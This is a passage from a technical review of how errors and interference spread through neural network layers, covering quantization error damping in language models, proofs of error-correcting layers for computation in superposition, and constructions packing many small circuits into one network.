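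The activation function also affects noise, because it multiplies a small error by its slope at that point and therefore multiplies the variance by the slope squared. In a network of averaging neurons, noise from earlier layers cannot grow if the slope never exceeds 1. Semenova and colleagues simulated 12 layers with an S-shaped activation function of adjustable steepness. With a maximum slope of 1, the variance stayed about the same from layer to layer. With a maximum slope of 1.5, it grew quickly and then leveled off. With steeper functions, it leveled off sooner but at a higher value.

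But a gentle slope also shrinks the signal. In the averaging network, ten layers with a maximum slope of 1 turn inputs of 0 and 1 into 0.35 and 0.65. The function with a maximum slope of 1.5 has two stable values, about 0.13 and 0.87. Its slope at those values is 0.44, so each layer reduces a small error by more than half. Noise grows only for signals between them. Von Neumann's restoring stage works the same way.

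In a trained layer, the noise variance changes by a factor of roughly Σwⱼ² times the average squared slope, so large weights can amplify noise even when every slope is below 1. Semenova and colleagues checked their formulas on three networks trained without noise: one classified handwritten digits, one classified pictures of clothing, and one predicted a chaotic time series. The formulas were accurate, but these networks had only two hidden layers, too few to test how noise builds up with depth.

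### Rounding error in language models

Engineers often compress language models by quantization, which rounds each weight to a few bits. Every rounded layer adds an error to the residual stream, so quantization is a test of how errors grow in much deeper networks. Like interference, the error is determined by the weights and the input.

Chen, Beyer and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Post-Training Quantization Work?*, rounded the weights of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight language model with 64 blocks, to 4 bits. Its average accuracy on six benchmarks fell by only 0.43 percentage points. When they rounded a version of the model with random, untrained weights, the relative rounding error in the weights was almost the same, but the final error in the residual stream was 5.5 times larger. Something the model acquired in training therefore reduced the error.

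If e is the error that a block inherits and δ is the error in what it adds to the residual stream, then

|e + δ|² = |e|² + |δ|² + 2 e·δ.

If the two errors are unrelated, the last term is about zero and the squared errors add up, as they did in the untrained model. In the trained model, δ tended to point against e, and over the first 48 blocks the last term canceled 50.2% of the contribution from |δ|². Nearly all of this opposition came from how blocks responded to the error in their input, rather than from the rounding of their own weights. As a causal test, Chen and colleagues removed the opposing part of δ in blocks 17 to 48 while keeping the size of δ the same. This made the final error, relative to the size of the residual stream, 2.94 times larger.

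This damping is partial and does not restore the correct state. The most likely next token still changed at 8% to 13% of positions, and the averages for error growth exclude the 0.28% of positions where the error became extreme. The damping also might not be error correction, because a block might shrink every difference between two states, including differences that carry meaning.

The damping depends on the size of the model. Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization Degradation in Large Language Models*, approximated the growth of the relative squared error R by

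R_(l+1) ≈ G_l R_l + Q_l,

where Q_l is the new error from block l and G_l is the factor by which the block multiplies the error that it inherits. If every block adds the same Q, the total after 30 blocks is about 10Q for G = 0.9, 30Q for G = 1 and 164Q for G = 1.1. In Qwen3 models with 3-bit weights, G stayed above 1 through the middle layers of the smaller models, while the larger ones mostly kept it near 1 or slightly below. The larger models also introduced less new error. At 3 bits, the model with 0.6 billion parameters kept 31% of its above-chance accuracy and the one with 14 billion kept 88%. At 2 bits, no model kept more than 8.4%.

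Random faults produce similar results. *Not All Errors Are Equal* (2026) found that computation faults in the early and middle blocks of three language models barely affected accuracy, while faults in the last three or four blocks consistently lowered it. The drop was small. On one benchmark, Phi scored 81.3% to 82.2% with faults in any of its first 29 blocks and 80.2% to 80.4% with faults in the last three. Later blocks may have reduced the errors caused by earlier faults, but accuracy is too coarse a measure to show how much error remained.

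A network that damps errors of one size may not damp much smaller ones. In *Numerical Instability and Chaos*, Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026) changed the input vectors of Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-OSS-20B by amounts near the limit of 32-bit precision. Most of these changes had no effect on the final state, but a few caused rounding differences that multiplied in the early layers. The resulting change in the final state was still small, at most about 0.015, and mattered mainly when two next tokens were almost tied. The difference in error size may explain why these results differ from those of Chen and colleagues, whose rounding errors were about 15% of the size of the residual stream.

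### How much noise does ordinary training add?

A misfire in Judd and Munro's networks changed a unit's output by twice its size. Rounding during training causes much smaller errors. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) puts the relative error of one operation in BF16, a common 16-bit number format, at no more than about 0.4%. *TTrace* (2025), which studied models of up to 128 layers, found that round-off errors in the gradients stayed close to the precision of the format. The typical interference in the earlier example of 1,024 dimensions was 0.125, about 32 times the maximum BF16 error for one operation.

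Rounding during training is therefore a weak explanation for the damping in Qwen3-32B. Training has other sources of randomness, such as the choice of examples at each step, and Chen and colleagues leave open whether these cause the damping.

Interference is present at every training step, so training can counteract it without added noise. Training also has more ways to deal with interference than with random misfires. Misfires are unpredictable whatever the weights are, so a network that must work despite them needs redundancy. Interference depends on the weights, and training can reduce it at the source by giving features that often occur together less overlapping directions. Training can also leave the interference in place if it has little effect on the loss. Judd and Munro's result therefore does not automatically carry over to interference. Gradient descent can find an error-correcting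 code when random faults make one necessary, but interference may not make one necessary.

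## Proofs that a network can remove its own interference

Gradient descent can find a correcting layer only if one exists. Giving each feature its own two ReLUs takes too many neurons. Hänni and colleagues proved that a much narrower layer is enough when features are either present or absent and few are present at once. Their layer writes the features onto a shared set of neurons and rounds the neurons' values, rather than handling the features one by one.

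### Two definitions of a linear representation

Let f(x) be 1 if input x has a certain feature and 0 if it does not. Let a(x) be the activation and r the weights of a read-off. The layer represents the feature *weakly* if r·a(x) is larger for every input with the feature than for every input without it. The layer represents the feature *within error ε* if

|r·a(x) − f(x)| < ε for every allowed input x.

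An example from Hänni and colleagues shows the trouble with the weak definition. The inputs are all points (x₁, x₂) with coordinates between −1 and 1. One feature is present when x₁ is positive, the other when x₂ is positive. They state that no MLP layer, however wide, can make the AND of the two features linearly separable. That is not quite right, because three ReLUs can compute

ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(−x₁) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂),

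which equals the smaller of x₁ and x₂ and is positive exactly when both features are present. Their argument, that a layer with finite weights has a limited slope, does prove something slightly different: no layer can represent this AND within a fixed error below ½. At (0.001, 1) the AND is 1, and at (−0.001, 1) it is 0. To get both within 0.1, the output must rise by at least 0.8 over a distance of 0.002, which is a slope of 400, and points nearer the boundary need steeper slopes without limit. The three-ReLU formula avoids this only by leaving the gap as narrow as it was, so an inherited error slightly above 0.001 can reverse the answer.

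Features that a layer represents within a small error ε do not have this problem. The next layer can add two read-offs, subtract 1 and apply a ReLU. The sum is within 2ε of 0, 1 or 2, so the result is within 2ε of the correct AND. But the error bound doubles with each layer. A bound of 0.01 grows to 0.64 after six layers, so a deep network still needs correction.

### Computing every AND at once

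The universal-AND task is to compute the AND of every pair of m features. The direct solution gives each pair its own neuron, which takes 499,500 neurons for 1,000 features. Hänni and colleagues instead connect each feature to each neuron with a small probability p. Every connection has weight 1 and every neuron has a bias of −1, so a neuron outputs 0 unless at least two of its inputs are active. To read off the AND of a pair, they average the outputs of the neurons connected to both features.

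Suppose there are 10,000 neurons and p is 5%. Each feature then reaches about 500 neurons, and each pair shares about 25. If features A, B and C are active, the read-offs behave as follows:

- For A and B, each shared neuron outputs 1, or 2 if it is also connected to C. The average is about 1.05.
- For A and an absent feature, a shared neuron outputs something only if it is also connected to B or C. The average is about 0.10.
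- For two absent features, a shared neuron must be connected to at least two of A, B and C. The average is about 0.007.

Individual pairs scatter around these values because each average covers only about 25 neurons. For a fixed number of active features and a fixed error, the required width grows only as a power of log m, compared with m² for the direct solution. If the input features are also in superposition, each neuron collects the read-off errors of all the features it is connected to, which raises the required width to about m^(2/3), again ignoring logarithmic factors.

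A layer with random Gaussian weights and no bias can also compute ANDs. The AND of two features can be read by adding up the neurons where their weights have the same sign and subtracting the neurons where the signs differ. If one feature is absent, its weights do not affect any neuron's output, so the two groups cancel on average. If both are present, their weights reinforce each other in the same-sign neurons and partly cancel in the others, so the same-sign neurons have larger outputs on average after the ReLU. The ANDs can therefore be read from an untrained network. Hänni and colleagues point out that finding the AND of two concepts with a fitted read-off does not show that the network uses it.

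### A layer that rounds its neurons

Hänni and colleagues put a correcting layer after every AND layer to keep errors from multiplying. Suppose at most s features are active and the layer has d units. The correction works in three steps.

1. **Write.** The design assigns each feature a random set of about √(d/s) units, with a random sign for each. The layer reads every feature from the old activation and adds its value, with the right sign, to each of its units. Both operations are linear, so a single d × d matrix performs them together.
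2. **Round.** If the read-offs were perfect, every unit would hold a whole number, usually 0. Errors shift these numbers slightly. Each unit therefore applies a staircase function with levels −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, which is flat within 1/3 of each level.
3. **Read.** A later layer recovers a feature by averaging its units, after undoing the signs.

For example, take a million units and two million features, four of them active. Each feature then has about 500 units, and each unit receives about 1,000 features. Suppose the inherited read-off errors have a typical size of 0.004. With random signs, 1,000 of them add up to about √1,000 × 0.004 ≈ 0.13, which is well below 1/3, so the rounding removes almost all of it. The new code adds its own interference, because an absent feature shares on average one of its 500 units with the active features. This changes its read-off by about 1/500 = 0.002,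 which is half the typical inherited error.

This can fail in two ways. First, interference can push a unit more than 1/3 away from its correct level, which takes it off the flat part of the staircase. If the inherited errors were 0.01 instead of 0.004, this would happen to about 29% of the units, and the output errors would be about 0.013, larger than the inherited ones. Second, active features can collide. If three of them share a unit and their signs agree, the sum is 3, but the staircase returns 2.

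In general, ignoring logarithms, the layer tolerates an input error of about

d^(1/4) / (m^(1/2) s^(1/4))

and returns an error of about √(s/d). With few active features and m equal to d, it reduces an error of d^(−1/4) to d^(−1/2), or from about 0.03 to 0.001 for a million units. As m approaches d^1.5, the tolerated error falls to d^(−1/2) as well, and the layer gains at most a logarithmic factor. This is why the construction stops at about d^1.5 features.

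The random signs serve the same purpose as von Neumann's shuffle. If all 1,000 errors on a unit pushed the same way, they would add up to 4 instead of 0.13. The proof rules this out because the signs are independent of the incoming errors.

The same example shows how such a layer responds to disturbances. Suppose the old feature directions have length 1 and we add another vector of length 1 to the activation. If the vector points along an absent feature, all 500 of that feature's units move by a whole level, and the layer outputs the feature as present. If the vector points in a random direction, each read-off changes by about 0.001 and each unit by about 0.03, so the rounding removes the disturbance. A random vector would have to be about ten times as long to move a typical unit by 1/3. The rounding also removes small disturbances along a feature direction, but the layer is far more sensitive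 to feature directions than to random ones. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim looked for this pattern in language models.

### Deep circuits from narrow layers

Alternating AND layers with correcting layers gives a network of depth 2L that emulates a circuit of depth L. Ignoring logarithms, a circuit with m gates per layer needs a network of width m^(2/3)s². When few features are active, a network of width d can therefore emulate about d^1.5 gates per layer. L can be any polynomial in m, because the correcting layers keep the error from growing.

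In this theorem, the weights are chosen at random once. For any fixed input on which the circuit stays sparse, the probability that they fail shrinks faster than any power of m. The sum of these probabilities over polynomially many gates and layers is still negligible. If s is constant, the number of allowed inputs is also polynomial, and the same sum shows that a single choice of weights works for all of them, which the classical theorems on faulty gates do not guarantee.

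The theorem's statement omits large constants. Each staircase takes eight ReLUs, so the correcting layer in the example uses eight million. Giving each of the two million features its own two ReLUs would take only four million. Because the number of features can grow faster than the number of units, the construction eventually uses fewer ReLUs than this alternative, but in this example that happens only above about four million units. The proof for universal AND also gives a loose bound. For inputs that are not in superposition, the width it requires is proportional to (log m)⁸/ε². With 1,000 features, (ln m)⁸ is about five million, ten times the number of pairs, although the example above used only 10,000 neurons.

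### How many features can a layer compute?

*On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* shows how a network can remove its errors completely between layers. Adler and Shavit store each feature as a pattern of 1s on a random set of order log m neurons. One n × n matrix converts the features from the old code to a new one. In the simplest task, which only rearranges the features, this leaves each neuron with an error of order m(log m)²/n². If n is a large enough multiple of √m log m, the error is below 1/4. A few more steps with biases and ReLUs then round values near 0 to exactly 0 and values near 1 to exactly 1. No error is left over, so any number of layers can follow.

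This code is much sparser than the one in Hänni and colleagues' correcting layer, where each feature occupies about √(d/s) units. A neuron therefore picks up errors from fewer features, and the number of features can come close to n² instead of n^1.5. Each read-off is less accurate, with errors of order 1/log m, but thresholding removes the errors before they build up.

Adler and Shavit compute ANDs by giving each gate its own random set of neurons, which they call an output channel. Both inputs of the gate write to this channel, and a bias of −1 leaves a signal only where both arrive. This works as long as each input feeds few gates. An input that feeds very many would activate too many channels, so the full construction handles such inputs separately. It computes m′ ANDs without error in a constant number of layers, using on the order of √m′ log m′ neurons.

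This is close to the best possible. There are m′! ways to assign m′ different ANDs to m′ outputs, and a network that can be set up for any of them needs at least log₂(m′!) bits of parameters. For a million ANDs, that is about 18.5 million bits, and a square matrix of 8-bit weights needs at least 1,520 rows to hold them. With a fixed number of bits per weight and a fixed number of layers, n must be at least of order √(m′ log m′), so n neurons can compute at most on the order of n²/log n features. They can store far more features than that, a number exponential in n.

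The limit also holds for networks that are always wrong on a fixed fraction of their inputs, if that fraction is below one half. The proof uses error-correcting codes in a new way, treating each possible function as a codeword and the function's outputs as symbols. If the functions differ on enough inputs, we can still tell from a partly wrong network's outputs which function it was set up for.

Neither version of the limit applies to a single fixed function. A random layer makes every pairwise AND readable even when m is a high power of the width. This is consistent with the limit because the weights of the read-offs specify which AND is which, and the count does not include those weights. The limit does apply to a network that has to pass chosen results to its next layer.

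For a million gates, ignoring constants and logarithms, Hänni and colleagues' construction needs a width of about 10,000 and Adler and Shavit's about 1,000. Including the one logarithm that Adler and Shavit state raises their figure to about 14,000, so we cannot tell from these formulas which design would be smaller in practice. Adler and Shavit's basic construction also allows only two active inputs. Allowing v active inputs multiplies the width by a factor of order v2^v log m, and for v = 16 the term v2^v alone is about a million. Hänni and colleagues' width grows only as s².

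### Sharp widths for one layer

*Two Geometries of Computation in Superposition* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), also titled *The Ball and the Box*, works out the constants for a simpler system. A vector of d dimensions stores m features in random Gaussian directions, and k randomly chosen features are active. Each pair of features has its own threshold unit, which adds the values read from the vector for the two features and outputs 1 if the sum exceeds a cut-off. Without interference, the sum would be 0, 1 or 2, depending on how many of the pair are active. The results concern only the width of the stored vector, because the system has as many units as pairs.

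Take m = 2²⁰ features, or about a million, with k = 32 active. The widths depend on two numbers,

λ₁ = √(2 ln k) ≈ 2.63 and λ₀ = √(2 ln(m − k)) ≈ 5.27.

These are first-order estimates of the size of the largest error among the active features and the largest among the absent ones, in units of the typical error √(k/d).

| Cut-off | Goal | Formula | Dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midpoint, 1.5 | Expected number of errors vanishes | 8k(λ₁² + λ₀²) | 8,870 |
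| Midpoint, 1.5 | Every output correct | 4k(λ₁ + λ₀)² | 7,990 |
| Optimized | Expected number of errors vanishes | 2k(√2 λ₁ + √(λ₁² + λ₀²))² | 5,910 |
| Optimized | Every output correct | k(3λ₁ + λ₀)² | 5,550 |

The lowest figure, 5,550 dimensions, is easy to check. At that width the typical error is about 0.076, so the largest error is about 0.2 among the active features and 0.4 among the absent ones. The highest sum for a pair with one active feature is 1 + 0.2 + 0.4 = 1.6, and the lowest sum for a pair with two active features is 2 − 0.2 − 0.2 = 1.6. In a narrower vector these ranges overlap, so no single cut-off can separate them. The best cut-off is 1.6 instead of 1.5 because absent features far outnumber active ones and therefore produce the largest upward errors.

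The two goals need different widths because rare draws with very many errors raise the average. Such draws occur because the pairs share read-offs. About 33.6 million pairs have one active feature, but their sums all come from the same 32 active read-offs and the same million absent ones, so a single unusually high active read-off can produce errors with a great many absent partners. In this example, the widths differ by 11% at the midpoint cut-off and 7% at the optimized one. The difference approaches a factor of two only when m is vastly larger than k.

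Simulations by Li and colleagues show that the expected number of errors can exceed one even when most draws have none. With 1,024 active features out of about 10¹², the midpoint cut-off and 1.2 times the estimated threshold width, every output was correct in 96% of 4,096 draws, but the exact expected number of errors was 2.3.

A low average fraction of wrong outputs is a much weaker standard. That fraction goes to zero whenever d/k grows without limit, however many features there are. At the estimated threshold, with the same numbers of features and an optimized cut-off, about 85% of draws contained at least one wrong output, but the expected fraction of wrong outputs was only 7 × 10⁻²². A network could therefore get almost every output right on average and still pass at least one false result to the next layer on most inputs.

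The widths in the table describe the limit in which k and m/k grow without bound, and 32 is not large. Replacing λ₁ and λ₀ with exact quantiles of the normal distribution lowers the 5,550 to about 3,430, but that figure marks the middle of a gradual transition. In simulations with 64 active features out of 64⁴, every output was correct in only about 14% of draws at the corresponding width, and reaching 99% takes about 2.2 times that width.

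The guarantee also covers only random sets of active features. An adversary who knows the stored directions can pick features whose errors all add in the same direction. When m is vastly larger than k, protecting against every such choice requires a width of order k² log m instead of k log m.

Li and colleagues also compare these results with a system that first decides whether each feature is present and then computes exact ANDs. In the example, this system needs about 2,000 dimensions instead of 5,550. Correcting the features before combining them reduces the stored width by almost two-thirds, but requires one threshold unit for each of the million features.

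Storing the results is harder than computing them. With 32 active features, 496 pairs have an AND of 1. By the first-order formula, a new vector holding the results for all 550 billion pairs would need about 58,700 dimensions for the next layer to read them with an expected number of errors that approaches zero. A practical network could keep only a small selection of the ANDs.

### Do the assumptions fit real networks?

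All three sets of proofs assume Boolean features. The corrections depend on this assumption because they round values to fixed levels, which would erase finer differences in strength. Hänni and colleagues list the assumption as a limitation and suggest extending the theory to features with several levels or continuous values. A large network can also contain many small networks that compute with graded values, but it cannot remove their errors by this kind of rounding.

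The features must also be sparse, and in a deep circuit they must stay sparse at every layer. Repeated universal ANDs would soon violate this, because 4 active features give 6 active pairs, then 15, then 105. The theorem for deep circuits therefore applies only to circuits whose gates rarely output 1. Hänni and colleagues consider it an open question whether even a significant fraction of the features in real networks are sparse.

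Any such result probably requires sparsity. Adler and Shavit report that, as the complexity theorist Ryan Williams observed, the Orthogonal Vectors Conjecture would be false if a single layer could compute m′ ANDs with asymptotically fewer than m′/log m′ neurons and no limit on the number of active inputs. The conjecture is a standard assumption about how fast certain search problems can be solved.

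Proving that these networks exist does not show that training would find them. The result on random weights partly answers this objection for computing ANDs, since the ANDs are already readable in the random network from which gradient descent starts. There is no comparable result for the correcting layer. Its input weights must match the previous layer's code, and its biases must place the steps of each staircase between whole numbers. Random weights would not meet these requirements. Studying small networks trained on the universal-AND task is one way to see what gradient descent does instead. In the proofs, each layer also gets a new random code, independent of the errors that reach it. Training adjusts all the layers together, so the errors in a trained network could reinforce each other in ways that the proofs exclude, or cancel more thoroughly than random signs would allow.

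## Many small networks inside one: how errors spread over layers

The corrections in the previous section round every value to a fixed level, so they cannot preserve features that vary in strength. In *Circuits in Superposition*, Bushnaq and Mendel (2024) looked for a construction without this restriction. They asked how many small neural networks, which they call circuits, a larger one can contain if only a few run at a time. The circuits can compute anything as long as they tolerate a little noise.

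Suppose a large network with D neurons per layer contains T circuits, each with d neurons per layer. If every circuit had its own neurons, D/d circuits would fit. Superposition allows more, as long as at most z circuits are active on any input. An inactive circuit receives an input of zero and should output zero. At every layer, a read-off should recover each circuit's activations with a small error.

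### The mistake in the first construction

In the 2024 design, the large network had a residual stream, and each circuit read from and wrote to its own random subspace of that stream. Bushnaq and Mendel calculated how much error one layer adds. They concluded that, ignoring logarithmic factors, the large network needs about z times as many weights as all the circuits combined.

A recalculation gave the same error for one layer but showed that the errors grow too fast over several layers. One of the two later traced the problem to the matrix that writes the neurons' outputs back to the residual stream. This matrix is a sum of T parts, one per circuit, and each part writes back whatever it reads. An inactive circuit shares some neurons with active ones, so its part reads a small false signal and writes it back, with no nonlinearity in between to block it. With thousands of inactive circuits,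 these false signals add up, and the next layer takes them as input.

Linsefors and Bushnaq (2025) published a corrected construction in *Circuits in Superposition 2*. They replaced the residual network with a plain MLP, in which a ReLU follows every matrix multiplication, and changed how the circuits share neurons. The main conclusion is still that the number of circuits that fit grows in proportion to the number of weights in the large network, rather than the number of neurons.

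### How circuits share neurons

The corrected construction divides the D large neurons into d groups. The first neuron of every circuit goes into the first group, the second neuron into the second group, and so on. Two neurons of the same circuit therefore never share a large neuron, which matters because they are often active together.

Each small neuron has copies on S large neurons within its group, and the read-off is the average of those copies. Any two circuits share at most one large neuron per group. If an active circuit puts a value of 1 on a shared neuron, the other circuit's average changes by only 1/S.

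To keep the overlap this small, the construction spaces each neuron's copies evenly and varies the spacing. With three copies, for example, one circuit could use positions 0, 5 and 10 and another 0, 7 and 14. These sequences share only position 0. Linsefors and Bushnaq choose the spacings by their prime factors so that no two sequences share more than one position.

This rule limits the number of copies. A group has D/d neurons, and no two circuits can use the same pair of neurons within it. Counting pairs gives

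T × S(S − 1) ≤ (D/d)(D/d − 1).

If a large network has D = 4,096 and its circuits have d = 8, each group has 512 neurons. Each small neuron can then have at most 16 copies with 1,000 circuits, or at most five with 10,000. The method of even spacings doesn't reach these limits.

The construction also randomly reassigns circuits to neurons in every layer. An inactive circuit picks up errors from the active circuits whose neurons it shares. If it shared neurons with the same circuits in the next layer, it would return those errors to the circuits that caused them, and the errors would add up systematically. Linsefors and Bushnaq noticed this only when they wrote the code.

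### Three sources of error

*Overlap* is the error from active circuits whose signals land on shared neurons. Each circuit uses S of the D/d neurons in a group, so two circuits share one with a probability of about S²d/D. If they do, the error is 1/S of the signal. The mean squared error from one active circuit is therefore

(S²d/D) × (1/S²) = d/D,

and z active circuits together cause a typical error of √(zd/D). The number of copies cancels out, so extra copies do not reduce the typical overlap error. They reduce the worst case, in which an unlucky inactive circuit shares neurons with all z active ones and has an error of z/S.

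*Propagation* is the error that a layer receives from the one before. The large weight matrix contains the weights of all T circuits, including the idle ones, so it multiplies any error in an idle circuit's read-off by that circuit's weights and spreads the result to every circuit that shares neurons with it. If nothing blocked these errors, each layer would multiply them by about √(Td/D). This factor is greater than 1 whenever the circuits have more neurons in total than the large network, which is the only case that needs superposition.

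Inactive circuits must therefore ignore small inputs. If an inactive circuit still outputs exactly 0 when its input has a small error, then a large neuron that serves only inactive circuits stays off and blocks the error. Errors can then pass only through the few neurons that an active circuit is using. Those neurons can't block the errors without also blocking the signal.

The *switching* error comes from neurons that interference turns on or off at the wrong time. Suppose a neuron's input from its circuit is −0.2, so the ReLU should output 0, but interference adds 0.5. The neuron outputs 0.3, so the error is 0.3 rather than the full 0.5. If the circuit's input is 0.2 and interference adds −0.5, the neuron outputs 0 instead of 0.2, so the error is −0.2 rather than −0.5. Linsefors and Bushnaq leave this term out because the error is smaller in size than the interference that caused it, and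 the other two terms already count that interference in full.

### From one layer to the next

The first layer has no inherited error, because the designer can place the inputs wherever the first layer needs them. Its only error is overlap, with a typical size of √(zd/D) on each inactive circuit. In the second layer, an active circuit's neurons are open, and each of them also serves many inactive circuits. The errors of those circuits enter the active circuit, multiplied by √(Td/D). The result is

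√(zd/D) × √(Td/D) = √(zTd²/D²).

After that, an inactive circuit discards its inherited error at every layer and picks up a new overlap error, so its error stays about the same size. Nothing resets the error in an active circuit, so its squared error grows by zTd²/D² per layer, and its total error at layer l is √((l − 1)zTd²/D²).

The table applies these formulas to the example, with four active circuits and signals of size 1. It ignores constant factors.

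| Quantity | 1,000 circuits | 10,000 circuits |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap error on an inactive circuit | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Growth per layer if nothing blocked errors | 1.4 times | 4.4 times |
| Propagation error on an active circuit, layer 2 | 0.12 | 0.39 |
| Propagation error on an active circuit, layer 5 | 0.25 | 0.78 |
| Worst overlap error, with the most copies possible | 0.25 | 0.80 |

If each circuit had its own neurons, the large network would fit 512 circuits with no interference. By sharing neurons, it can run about twice as many with modest errors, at least for a few layers. With 20 times as many, the error approaches the size of the signal by the fifth layer. The relative size of the propagated error also depends on T. Overlap between active circuits adds an error of about 0.08. At layer 2, the propagated error is 1.6 times as large as this overlap error for 1,000 circuits and five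 times as large for 10,000.

### Capacity for computing and for storing

In the main formula, the squared error is z times the fraction of the large network's weights that the circuits would fill if they did not overlap. This is because one layer of all the circuits together has Td² weights, and one layer of the large network has D². In the example, 1,000 circuits have 64,000 weights per layer, or 0.4% of the 16.8 million available.

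For a fixed error, T can grow in proportion to D²/(zd²), so doubling the width allows four times as many circuits. Storage grows much faster. Linsefors and Bushnaq used the noise estimates in *Some costs of superposition* to calculate how many circuits' activations a layer can hold if the network never has to compute with them. Ignoring constants, the number is

(1/d) e^(D/(8zd)).

This is about 1.1 million circuits for D = 4,096 and about ten trillion for D = 8,192. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* describes the same contrast for logical operations as an exponential gap. A stored feature uses no weights until something reads it, whereas each independent circuit needs enough weights to specify what it does. The number of directions that fit into a layer is therefore a poor guide to how many separate computations the network can perform on them.

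*Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) attributes the near-quadratic capacity of Adler and Shavit's networks to their use of a threshold after every stage. *Circuits in Superposition 2* also relies on a threshold, but only to separate inactive circuits from active ones. The values inside an active circuit remain graded and keep their errors.

The capacity is lower if every circuit has to be accurate on every input. Linsefors and Bushnaq estimate the largest error by treating each choice of active circuits as a new draw from a bell curve. There are about 41 billion ways to choose four circuits out of 1,000, and each choice produces four errors. The largest of these 166 billion errors would be about 7.2 times the typical one (0.89 compared with 0.12). To keep every error small, T can be at most about D²/(z²d²), ignoring logarithmic factors. This limit is lower by another factor of z.

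The draws are not fully independent, because the assignment of neurons is fixed. In the single-layer system that Li and colleagues analyzed, it is still safe to treat the errors as independent, because shared read-offs only make the extreme errors smaller. Their theorem does not cover errors that pass through several layers.

### A test with hand-set weights

*Rotations in Superposition* (2025) tested the theory on a network whose weights were calculated instead of trained. Each circuit rotates a two-dimensional vector of length 1 by its own random angle, once in each of five layers. The main test put 557 circuits with four neurons each into a network with 1,000 neurons per layer, using six copies of every circuit neuron. Only 250 circuits would fit if they shared no neurons. With six copies, the even spacings allowed at most 557 circuits, although the limit from counting pairs is 2,075.

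A plain rotation cannot ignore small inputs, because it is linear and preserves the length of an error as well as that of a signal. Each circuit therefore has a marker, α, which is 1 if the circuit is active and 0 if it is not. If r is one coordinate of the rotated vector, the circuit computes

ReLU(r + 2α − 1) − α.

With α = 1, this is ReLU(r + 1) − 1, which equals r because r is never below −1. With α = 0, it is ReLU(r − 1), which is 0 for any error smaller than 1.

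Two of the circuit's four neurons pass the marker to the next layer using the two-ReLU function g from the first section, which sets values below 0.25 to 0 and values above 0.75 to 1. A single neuron computing ReLU(2α − 1) would also remove small errors from inactive markers, but it would double any error in an active marker at every layer.

The markers also violated the assumption in *Circuits in Superposition 2* that different circuits have uncorrelated weights. All 557 circuits handle their markers with the same weights, so the interference between them has a consistent direction and accumulates. The test used a modified construction that splits each circuit's weights into the average over all circuits and a remainder. It embeds the average separately and adds small negative weights elsewhere to cancel the consistent interference.

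The baseline for each circuit is to guess the average answer whatever the input, which gives an error of 1. The tests covered every circuit when one was active, and 55,700 random combinations when two or three were active.

| Active circuits | Rotations for which the average circuit beat the guess | Rotations for which every circuit beat the guess |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 4 | First 2 |
| 2 | First 3 | First 1 |
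| 3 | First 3 | None |

The paper also adapts the error formulas to these circuits. The predictions were good while the errors were small, but increasingly too low as the errors grew. With one active circuit, the adapted formula predicts a mean squared error of only about 0.03 after the fifth rotation, but by then the average circuit was no better than the guess.

The constants that the main formula leaves out make a large difference here. According to zTd²/D², going from one active circuit to two should double the squared error. In the adapted formula, the squared error after the second rotation rises nearly twentyfold, from about 0.008 to 0.14. Most of this increase comes from the weights that all the circuits share and from overlap between the active circuits.

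### How the errors get out of control

The predictions assume that neurons serving only inactive circuits stay off. With one active circuit, only 24 of the 1,000 neurons should be on. In the test, errors switched on extra neurons, which let more errors through, which switched on still more neurons. The paper calls this a "seizure" and suggests that it begins in the markers of inactive circuits.

Errors could begin to spread when an inactive circuit shares neurons with active ones. If it shares a neuron with one active circuit, its marker reads 1/6, and g resets that to 0. If it shares neurons with two, its marker can read 2/6, which is above the cut-off of 0.25 and partly survives. Each large neuron also serves about 13 circuits, so several errors that would be harmless separately can together switch it on. Once a marker is wrong, its circuit no longer ignores small inputs. The theory predicts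 that mean squared errors grow in proportion to depth, but in the test they grew faster.

According to an author's comment on the post, the framework works when T(d/D)² is below about 0.004. For D = 1,000 and d = 4, that allows 250 circuits, the same number that would fit with dedicated neurons. In general, superposition fits 0.004 × D/d times as many circuits as dedicated neurons, so on this estimate it helps only when the large network is more than 250 times as wide as a circuit. In the example with D = 4,096 and d = 8, about 1,050 circuits would fit, roughly twice the number with dedicated neurons. The 0.004 threshold comes from one kind of circuit at one depth, so other circuits might do better or worse.

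Layers that only correct errors, like those of Hänni and colleagues, could clean the markers, but they could clean the rotated vectors only if the circuits used a limited set of angles. The network could also store the markers at the start and copy them forward without recomputing them, which would suit this test because the set of active circuits never changes. The paper rejects this option because the method was meant to be general, and in a real network the results of early layers probably determine which circuits run later.

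### What the construction suggests about trained networks

Any neuron that carries a signal also carries errors, so Linsefors and Bushnaq tentatively predict that each circuit in a real network uses only a small fraction of the neurons. The network as a whole can still have many active neurons. In GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, about 20% of MLP neurons are active at a time, far more than in their construction. A network can suppress errors without a low activation rate because, as they point out, active neurons can block errors too. For example, ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) is flat when x is above 1, because both neurons are active and a small change in x affects both equally and cancels out.

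These predictions come from a design that was chosen partly because it is easy to analyze. Training may produce a different one. *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026) reverse-engineers a small trained network but leaves open whether deeper ones learn anything like error-correction layers.

The result of the rotation test made the researchers doubt that language models contain huge numbers of independent circuits. They suggest two ways a model could still memorize many facts. Many lookups may be shallow, so that errors have few layers in which to build up. Lookups may also share neurons. For example, a model could use the same neurons for "the Eiffel Tower is in Paris" and "the capital of France is Paris", because both have the same answer and interference between them would do no harm. One of the researchers reports very early results from splitting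 GPT-2's weights into independent components, in which a layer rarely had more components than neurons. If that holds for larger models, they may operate far below the quadratic limit and have much less interference to remove.

### A design without intermediate errors

In *Ping pong computation in superposition* (2025), Alex Gibson rejects letting small errors pass from layer to layer, because neural networks can have very large Lipschitz constants. A network's Lipschitz constant is the largest factor by which it can magnify a change in its input. If that factor is large, a formula that ignores constants is of little use for a network of realistic size. Gibson prefers designs that work perfectly on most inputs and fail completely on the rest, because they are easier to analyze.

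His own design works when exactly one circuit is active. It divides a layer into D/d blocks of d neurons and assigns each circuit a pair of blocks, i and j. The calculation then goes back and forth between them:

1. The circuit's input starts in block i, and some extra neurons carry the labels of both blocks.
2. The label of block j controls a large negative bias, which forces every block except j to zero in the next layer.
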